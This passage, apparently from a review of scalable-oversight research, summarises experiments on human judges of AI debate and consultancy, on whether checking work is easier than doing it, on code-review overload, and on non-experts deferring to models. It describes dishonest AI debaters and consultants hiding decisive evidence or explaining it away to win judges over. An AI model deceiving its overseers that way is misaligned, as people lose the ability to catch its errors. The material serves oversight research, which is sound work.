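Some of the same researchers then changed the design for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges could now see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could take as long as they liked, ask questions and request more rounds. A debater could never be sure that a false claim would go unanswered, because there might always be another round.

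The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal reasoning. Most people had got each question wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone had got it right with unlimited time.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debates were on average 68% as long as consultancies, and they revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that perfect judging would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys.

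The ten-percentage-point difference is promising but not secure. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The researchers also began collecting consultancies in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed in between. When they allowed for differences between judges, the result remained barely statistically significant.

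Judges varied widely in accuracy. Every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no errors in the 36 debates they judged between them. Two judges of average accuracy would do that about once in 500 attempts, though a perfect record is less surprising when the pair is chosen afterwards for having the best results. Both had co-written the study, so they had thought about the format more than most judges would have.

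Many judges were also overconfident. When they gave an answer at least a 95% chance in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. This hurt their scores, which averaged −0.89. A judge who was right 84% of the time and reported 84% in every debate would have scored about −0.75 after penalties. In consultancies, judges averaged −1.24 and would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping there.

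The team also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the expert. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 was poor at both jobs. It repeated quotations and often made it obvious when it was defending a wrong answer. The result is now dated because it reflects the skill of AI debaters in 2023 more than the merits of debate.

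### A thousand hours of judging AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger debater and a larger team of human judges. Their main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive one. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument.

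The team recruited 30 people through an annotation company at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions with the answers shown. After another week of tests, it kept 21, chosen by how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions. It didn't select them by accuracy because a developer supervising a more capable system wouldn't have the right answers. Across the whole project, people spent over a thousand hours judging.

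In the final test, on 47 questions, judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions. Comparing the 88% with Michael and colleagues' 84% doesn't show that AI debaters had become better than human ones, because the questions, the judges and their training all differed.

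Khan and colleagues also tested whether the judge's questions mattered. In half the debates the judge could comment between rounds, and in the other half the judge read a finished transcript. Accuracy was the same in both. This is surprising, because in Michael and colleagues' pilot debates without questions, debaters repeated the same points and judges stayed confused about basic matters. The difference may be that Khan and colleagues told their debaters to criticise the opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third, which judges might otherwise have had to ask them to do.

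The experiment's most important finding for the theory came from AI judges. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive. Debate can remain useful as models improve only if more persuasive debaters continue to make judges more accurate. The models in the experiment are long out of date, but a 2026 experiment with human judges also found gains from debate and none from consultancy.

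### Where judges went wrong

Both teams read every session that ended in a wrong decision and recorded what had contributed to it. One session could have several faults.

| Fault | Michael and colleagues, debate | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
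| The judge overlooked or misread something important | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | Not possible | Not possible |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not possible | 52% | Not possible | 74% |

In a further 8% of the mistaken debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge changed their mind and stopped before anyone could answer their new reasoning. These debates and the ones that judges stopped after one round make up a third of the errors. The percentages correspond to about 24 mistaken debates, so a third is only about eight. A simple remedy is to require at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly for this reason.

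The faults in debate look easier to correct than those in consultancy. A better honest debater would choose better quotations, and a more careful judge would notice them. But more skilled debaters would also defend wrong answers more convincingly, and a more skilled dishonest consultant would be better at hiding the decisive passage. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 12 found debates easier to judge than consultancies and three saw no difference.

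### What the experiments spare the judge, and what they demand

These judges had an easier job than a judge of real AI systems might. They chose between two answers, knowing that one was right and that somebody was defending it. The stories took perhaps half an hour to read in full, and the software confirmed every exact quotation. Because the stories were fiction, judges also started with almost no opinion about the answers. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Someone judging the drug debate might already have an opinion, perhaps because they take the drug or distrust the company that makes it.

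The job still demanded patience. A judge who feels 90% sure after two good opening statements has to ask for a reply that probably won't change their mind. In Khan and colleagues' survey, seven of the 16 judges said more than three rounds would be useful.

Judges also needed training to express doubt as a number. Khan and colleagues at first showed trainees a score that, like the logarithmic one, rewarded honest probabilities. Many concluded that they should always give the most extreme answer allowed. The team removed the score and had the judges spend an hour or two on an online game that teaches calibration. In the final test, the judges were, if anything, too cautious. Among the debates judged from a finished transcript, the researchers then kept only those in which the judge was at least 75% confident. This left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A developer could use those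 answers and send the remaining questions to someone else.

Judges may find it harder to resist fluent argument. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, AI judges decided correctly more often when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations with arguments, and they did worst with arguments alone. The dishonest side could use the arguments to explain away the evidence. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done best with extracts and no arguments. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from having two opponents choose what the judge reads, and their arguments may sometimes do harm. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a debate more natural to read that way, though 13 of the 16 judges surveyed said they relied mostly on the quotations.

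### Is it only the hidden text?

A sceptic could say that these experiments prove little. The debaters had a story the judge could not read, so of course the judge did better after hearing parts of it. On this view, debate is just a slow way of passing on a text, and the gain would vanish if the judge could read the text too. Parrish and colleagues' results fit this view, since their judges could see the passage and gained nothing from the arguments.

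Other tests by Khan and colleagues also support the sceptic. When one model served as both debaters and judge, with no text hidden from the judge, debate usually led to worse answers than asking the model directly. When GPT-4 debated and Claude 2, a weaker model, judged, Claude 2 did no better than it did alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. Those models are now obsolete, and neither test involved human judges.

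Defenders of the design have a good reply, which is that access to the hidden text can't by itself explain why debate beat consultancy. A consultant holds the same text as the debaters and can quote as much of it per round. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. Access to the text can still explain why judges beat the 60% that people managed without any help.

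*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two explanations more cleanly, though its judges were language models. The researchers compared one-round debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. Debaters can't respond to each other in a single round either, so the judge sees the same format in both. The two methods led to equally accurate decisions before training, but debate led to more accurate ones afterward. Since the text and the format were the same, the most likely cause is that training models to beat an opponent taught them to write arguments that help a judge more.

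Michael and colleagues also argue that hiding the text makes the experiment more realistic. A judge who can skim the story may ignore the debaters, as Parrish and colleagues' judges perhaps did. Someone supervising a system that knows far more than they do will have to rely on the information it selects.

Both teams acknowledge that the reply doesn't cover a gap in reasoning ability. Khan and colleagues add that their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Debaters in the drug case can quote the table on page 140. But if the dispute were over whether the trial's statisticians had used the right method, both debaters could quote the same paragraph accurately, and the judge would have to work out which had understood it.

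## Is checking work easier than doing it?

A judge who has to work out which debater understood a trial's statistics almost has to do the statistics too. The arguments for demonstrating, evaluating, decomposing and judging first differ on how often checking is nearly as hard as doing. Reward modelling depends on people recognising good work more easily than they produce it, and debate depends on judges following arguments they could not have made. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't depend on either, because the person just does the task. If checking is no easier than doing, a developer may as well ask for demonstrations of any task that people can do.

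### Landing a spacecraft and captioning a photograph

Koppol and colleagues compared checking and doing directly. Half of their 144 participants worked with a simple game in which a lunar lander has to come down upright between two flags, and the other half worked with one-word captions for photographs. Everyone gave four kinds of feedback, five times each, in an order that varied from person to person. The study uses "Evaluating" only for marking the best part of something, and uses "Sorting" and "Categorizing" for what most researchers would call evaluation.

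| Label in the study | Lander task | Captioning task | Plain description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a caption | Demonstration |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one flight | Thumbs up or down for one caption | Approval or disapproval |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two flights | Pick the better of two captions | Pairwise comparison |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of one flight | Mark the parts of the photograph that best justify the caption | Marking the best part |

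People took longer to pick the better of two flights than to fly one, and they were more confident in their own flights than in their comparisons. In the captioning task, comparing two captions took about as long as typing one, and people were most confident when they typed the caption themselves. Marking the best part took the longest in both tasks, and people found it the most frustrating.

Giving a flight a thumbs up or down took about as long as flying, and people were about as confident in their ratings as in their flying. So the experiment doesn't show that doing a task is generally easier than checking it. But finer judgments took longer than flying, which is awkward for developers because a system can't learn which of two good flights is better if both get a thumbs up.

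Koppol and colleagues had expected feedback to become harder as the number of possible responses grew. Someone who presses one of four keys ten times has over a million sequences to choose from, but someone comparing two flights has only two options. The researchers suggest that people take shortcuts and never consider most of the sequences. A comparison allows fewer shortcuts. In one of the study's examples, a label could be "library" or "bookshop". A person typing their own caption can use whichever word comes to mind, while a person comparing the two has to decide whether the books are for sale.

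At the end, participants ranked the four activities. In the lander task they liked flying best, followed by comparing flights, giving a thumbs up or down, and marking. In the captioning task they ranked thumbs first and typing third. They didn't choose by speed alone, since in the lander task they preferred comparing to giving a thumbs up or down, even though comparing took longer.

The two measures of cognitive load gave conflicting results in the lander task, as they did in captioning. Participants were slower to react to the coloured circle while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down, but did not rate flying as significantly more effortful. Steering occupies the hands, which may be enough to delay another key press.

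The researchers chose simple versions of each activity. Almost anyone can steer with four keys or name what is in a photograph, so demonstration had few of its usual difficulties. People making comparisons may also have spent some of the extra time watching a second video. The study is good evidence that feedback which needs fewer key presses isn't necessarily less work, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that people find hard to do.

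### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

Steering a robot arm is much harder. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people, six of whom had worked in robotics, teach a robot to reach for a target while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. The participants steered the arm with a keyboard, after some time to practise.

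Each person used two systems. Ordinary IRL learned from five demonstrations, while DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons between possible movements. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated teacher would teach about equally well with either system. Each system inferred a goal, and the robot practised in simulation with that goal. Participants then watched the robot attempt the task in a new layout.

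Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred to train with that system. Both results had a p-value of 0.02, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the systems were equal. Many participants had struggled with the controls, and one described the IRL system as difficult for someone who isn't "kinetically gifted".

Even so, they did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), though with only 15 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Several blamed the wait, since the computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, or over 11 minutes for all 15. One also found it tricky to tell what they were being asked about in a comparison. Waiting for the questions and puzzling over them offset some of whatever effort people saved at the controls.

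Clumsy steering may be only part of why the IRL robot did badly. In several cases the system inferred that the person cared far more about avoiding the block than about reaching the target. When the new layout put the block closer, the robot did not try to reach the target. Palan and colleagues expect that demonstrations in more varied layouts would have helped.

The study also doesn't show that comparisons can replace demonstrations, because the preferred system used both. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons taught as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. The demonstration gave a rough idea of the goal, and the comparisons refined it. Adding two more demonstrations slowed learning for the robot arm, probably because the arm is so hard to control that the extra demonstrations were poor.

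Palan and colleagues also mention a reason to prefer checking that is unrelated to effort. Earlier research found that people want self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they do, so a perfect record of how someone drives would give the car the wrong goal. Comparing two drives would let that person indicate how they want the car to drive.

### Hard questions and awkward controls

Whoever picks the two options largely determines how hard they are to compare. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that asks whether you would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Nobody can answer that question, even though it splits the possible speeds in half.

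DemPref had chosen questions in roughly this way, looking for pairs where either answer would rule out many possible goals. Two identical movements can get a perfect score on that test, although the answer reveals nothing. The researchers replaced it with a measure that takes the person's own uncertainty into account:

Information from an answer = robot's uncertainty about what the person will say − person's own uncertainty when they answer

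Suppose a robot asks a person a question to learn which of two goals they have. It considers the goals equally likely, and each would lead to the opposite answer, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If the person can see the difference between the options clearly and will answer in line with their goal 95% of the time, their own uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the robot can expect to learn 0.71 bits. If the options are so alike that the person will answer in line with their goal only 55% of the time, the robot can expect to learn 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much. By this measure, the robot learns almost nothing from a question that is too hard for the person.

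Fifteen people tried both ways of choosing questions in two simulators, and 12 people tried them with the robot arm. Everyone answered 15 questions of each type in a mixed order, without knowing which was which. They rated the new questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulators, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the new questions' options apart. Developers can therefore make checking easier without changing the task. This gets harder as a model improves, though, because its results become more alike.

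The number of comparisons matters too. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, tested three ways to collect people's preferences. In the study, participants rated comparing every pair of robot settings as more of a burden than describing what they wanted in their own words, on every scale of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Their comments ranged from four to 226 words. Comparing every pair quickly becomes tedious, since six settings make 15 pairs and 12 make 66.

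How hard it is to demonstrate a task also depends on the controls. In *DexDirect* (2026), operators collected demonstrations by moving a robot's arm with their hands or by steering it remotely with one of two systems. Their workload scores averaged 2.01 when they moved the arm by hand, and 3.08 and 3.81 with the remote systems. Moving the arm by hand took physical effort, but it was less frustrating and took less thought than remote steering, which required operators to work out how their own movements would translate into the robot's.

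Answering comparison questions can still be less work than guiding a robot's arm by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered such questions with ratings from 12 people in an earlier study who corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the corrections, and overall workload was also lower for the questions. The researchers found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. People also reported less workload when the questions came with explanations, which is relevant to the complaint about puzzling comparisons.

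### Seven hours to do, two hours to check

All of these tasks take seconds or minutes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured checking on work that takes most of a day. OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average, to set tasks from their own jobs, such as producing legal documents, engineering designs and spreadsheets. Other experts in the same occupation then compared results from people and from AI models without knowing which was which.

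On a set of 220 tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. Checking took 27% as long as doing, which supports the case for evaluation, but each result still took nearly two hours of expert time to check. The ratio is approximate because experts estimated how long the tasks would take, and colleagues reviewed the estimates, whereas software recorded the time for checking. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for doing the same 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to about 19%.

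The checkers also started with no knowledge of the task, so their time probably includes reading the request and any files that came with it. Someone who had set the task might be quicker. Even after two hours each, two expert checkers agreed on which result was better only 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to work out when it pays to try a model first. They assume that an expert checks the model's result and does the whole task themselves if it isn't good enough:

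Expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − share of results that are good enough) × time to do the task

The expert saves time only if the good results save more time than the checking takes. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, this happens when the share of good results is higher than checking time divided by doing time, which is 27% here.

The researchers also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. Their formulas give the following average times for four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, compared with 404 minutes without a model.

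| Model | Results that beat the human expert's | One attempt, then do it yourself | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 882 minutes |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 382 minutes |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 317 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 291 minutes |

With GPT-4o, an expert who insisted on a good result would have checked eight attempts on average and spent more than twice as long as someone working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula overestimates the time that repeated attempts take, because people learn to give better instructions and to check faster.

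The formula also sets a high bar for quality, since it accepts only results that beat the human expert's. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing results as acceptable but worse than the human's. The formula is lenient in another way, because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of those losing results were "catastrophic", for example because the result gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

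Models have improved since then, and as they improve, checking makes up more of the remaining human work. With GPT-5, 39% of results are good enough, and checking takes up about 30% of the expert's time. If 90% were good enough, it would take up 73%. Even with a perfect model, the average time could not fall below 109 minutes if an expert still checked every result as thoroughly.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

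At software companies, models already do most of the work and people mostly check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

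The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without commenting, so reviewers did not examine twice as much code in detail. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review tools made up the difference, covering 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

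AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This is elapsed time, so it includes hours when the reviewer was doing something else and doesn't show that each review took more work. AI-authored pull requests received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers looked at them more closely rather than found more to fix.

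It is unclear how much the company lost by checking less. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the AI tools may have done it well enough. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain, so they treat the figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

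The main lesson for developers who rely on evaluation is that people with too much to check may check less carefully. An approval without a comment looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or glanced at it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

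### What makes a check cheap

Checking is easiest when there is a test to run. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while with pencil and paper. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order will fail 23 times before reaching 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to trust the person who found the numbers or know how they did it.

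Now suppose the answer is that no such numbers exist for 8,641. This is also true, but the checker has nothing to multiply. The obvious way to check is to divide 8,641 by each of the 24 primes below 93, which is what the first person had to do. Checking that something doesn't exist can mean repeating the search, whereas a claim that something exists often comes with evidence to check.

The two assessments of the drug trial differ in the same way. The clumsy one states that the table on page 140 contradicts the company's claim, so a checker can turn to that page. The fluent one implies that nothing in the report contradicts the claim, so a sceptical checker has to read all 200 pages.

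Reading the report takes 400 minutes and writing an assessment might take another 60, so doing the task would take 460. A full check takes at least 400 minutes, or 87% as long, so by the GDPval formula it is worthwhile only if at least 87% of the assessments are good enough. Looking up page 140 and thinking about it might take ten minutes, or 2% as long, and would be worthwhile even if nearly every assessment were bad.

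A short result is easier to check only if the evidence behind it is short too. A caption is quick to check because the evidence is a single photograph that the checker can see at once.

Checking is also easier when faults are visible. Anyone can see a robot arm hit a block, even if they could never have steered the arm around it, but nothing on a page shows that a fact is missing. Software falls in between. Crashes are obvious and developers can run tests automatically, but the tests cover only problems that somebody thought of, and code that will be hard to change later can pass them all.

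Debate and recursive reward modelling can both be seen as attempts to make checking faster. If an opponent or an AI assistant points the person to page 140, the check takes ten minutes instead of 400.

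## How much expertise does each job need?

An opponent or an AI assistant can point someone to a table on page 140, but the person still has to understand it. A developer whose people lack knowledge of the subject has to hire specialists or supply the knowledge some other way. If its people lack skill at the job itself, training or better selection might be enough.

Demonstration can be limited by skill or by knowledge, depending on the task. Almost anyone knows that a robot arm should go around a block, but few people can steer it well. For the drug report, anyone literate can write an assessment, but few know how trials can mislead. Evaluation takes little practice, so its main limit is knowledge, at least when the faults are not obvious.

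In decomposition, the people who answer the sub-questions need to understand only their own part of the problem, but the person who splits the question needs a skill that few people have practised. Ought's participants struggled to split reading questions that any of them could have answered alone. In debate, the debaters supply the knowledge, so the judge mainly needs to be good at weighing arguments.

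### A threshold for judges

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier that can lead judges to answers they would never have reached alone, provided they give up a mistaken belief once a debater exposes it. Otherwise they will reward whichever debater appeals to the belief, and training will produce debaters who exploit it. Debate should therefore work with judges above some level of ability and fail with those below it. Irving and Askell call this model only an intuition. The range between clear success and clear failure could be wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

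Some researchers hope to find or train unusually good judges, and take forecasting as their model. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. These "superforecasters" owed their success partly to methods that other people could learn. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, and the benefit was still there one or two years later.

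Unusually good judges, or "superjudges", might not be experts in the subject, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. But developers would need to recognise good judges without knowing the right answers, perhaps by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time. The judges' ability would also have to carry over to new subjects.

Khan and colleagues found that non-experts could judge debates about stories well, but only after the researchers had trained and selected them. Parrish and colleagues gave crowd workers much less preparation, and written arguments did not help them. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much preparation judges need.

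The evidence for a threshold is more direct when the judges are language models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose a solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics and a second model agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the verdicts in five of eight tests, and the three failures all involved less capable models. The judges in those three tests tended to summarise the critic's reasoning instead of checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, with smaller models, found no meaningful advantage for debate over consultancy.

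Even the more capable judges relied heavily on the critic. On one measure of correct verdicts, one of them scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. A commenter objected that this was not really debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. The results fit the threshold hypothesis, but they don't show whether people are above the threshold.

### Half an hour on the web

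A developer who can't afford specialists might give ordinary evaluators a search engine. A test called GPQA suggests how well this works on hard questions. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions to be difficult to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

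This is close to a worst case for searching, because the writers tried to make searching fail. But it shows that expertise can be hard to replace with access to facts. Someone who searches for the drug's name and "heart attack" may find only the company's press release. Searching for "combined outcome" would work better, but someone who knows that phrase already needs little help.

### When the experts disagree

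Experts' evaluations are not always reliable either. HealthBench is a test in which physicians mark whether a model's reply to a health question meets a written criterion, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases.

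Two physicians who graded 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, agreed with a kappa of 0.51. In a Chinese test, *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians each faced the same 82,500 decisions, and agreement was again substantial but uneven. Physicians also disagree outside AI work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% agreement overall, but only 48% on borderline cases.

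Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would not reduce disagreement much. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This result concerns only how strict physicians are. Some could still be right more often than others, but nobody can check that without an answer key.

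Better questions might reduce disagreement a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. For the drug report, this would mean physicians are more likely to disagree when they don't know which patients the question is about, but not when they know and find the evidence weak. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

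Agreement with experts is also weak evidence of expertise. An automated grader built to imitate the professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another.

### Non-experts with a model to question

A model might supply the knowledge that people lack. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests this on tasks where a model has more knowledge than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result. For the drug report, people with no medical training would question a model about the trial and write an assessment, which a cardiologist would then mark.

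Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU collection, many of which require specialised knowledge. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a QuALITY story, which was too little time to read the story in full. All the questions had four options, and participants could chat with a model as much as they liked. The study used published estimates of expert performance instead of recruiting experts.

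| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants developed sensible ways to question the model. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see if the model's answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

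There were only ten participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for scoring far above the others without help. The exclusions make sense because sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant knowledge, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real supervision. On the exam questions, the model's help raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to overestimating it. Even when the four-person vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions.

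### Why deferring looks like success

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026, first released in 2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. They were most accurate when they didn't consult the model. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

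Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They didn't find this pattern for the stories, where participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand. The evidence is indirect, since difficult questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But this strategy could produce scores similar to the experiment's even if no one caught the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

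Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the model gets 60% right, both on those 40 and on the rest. Working alone, the person scores 55 by answering the 40 they know and guessing 15 of the other 60 correctly. If they copy the model's answers to those 60 instead, they get 36 of them right and score 76. That is more than either the person or the model scores alone, even though the person has accepted all 24 of the model's mistakes on the questions they didn't know.

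The improvement over the model comes entirely from questions the person could have answered without it:

Gain over the model = share of questions the person knows × model's error rate on those questions

Here the gain is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. With a model that gets 90% right, it shrinks to four points. Once the model is right about everything the person knows, the gain disappears and the person misses every remaining mistake. Their overall score would still look excellent. If the model were right 95% of the time, someone who deferred to it on every unfamiliar question would also score 95% while catching none of its errors.

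A developer who trained a model on answers from people who defer to it would be training it on its own mistakes, which those people had approved. Experimenters can expose the problem by separately reporting people's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong, where someone who always defers to the model would score zero.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on harder questions, to see whether people could do better than deferring to the model. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model was right 75% of the time in both experiments. Participants knew it was usually right but not always.

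In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The instructions recommended the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers. Half of them had first read two model-written arguments, one for each possible answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

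Each participant got one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand. They answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly, fewer than they would have by tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed the model contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues report in the longer version of the paper that people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. This supports the idea behind debate, that people need to hear the other side, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

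The second experiment gave people more time and independent sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, so neither beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

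The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Their written explanations suggest this was because many found nothing that contradicted the model and took that as support. One participant who could not understand a legal question wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Someone who spends 20 minutes checking the fluent drug assessment could confirm that the trial took place, that it had 4,000 patients and that those on the drug did better, but these facts don't show that the drug prevents heart attacks.

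The lists of points to research were of limited use. Experts examined the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought that only 39% of the points, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the lists may also have distracted people from thinking about the answer.

Recchia and colleagues warn that their results for two simple methods are weak evidence about more elaborate ones, such as debates with several rounds. But their baseline, always deferring to the model, is demanding. In most debate experiments, a lone adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it gives 50% accuracy. In theirs, the model argued for the answer it thought was right, so deferring gave 75%. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten that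 baseline.

### Judging code without being able to program

Hiding a story from judges doesn't show how they would cope with a subject they don't understand. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which researchers at New York University tried to test this by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was correct. They could question the models and use a search engine. All five judges had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments.

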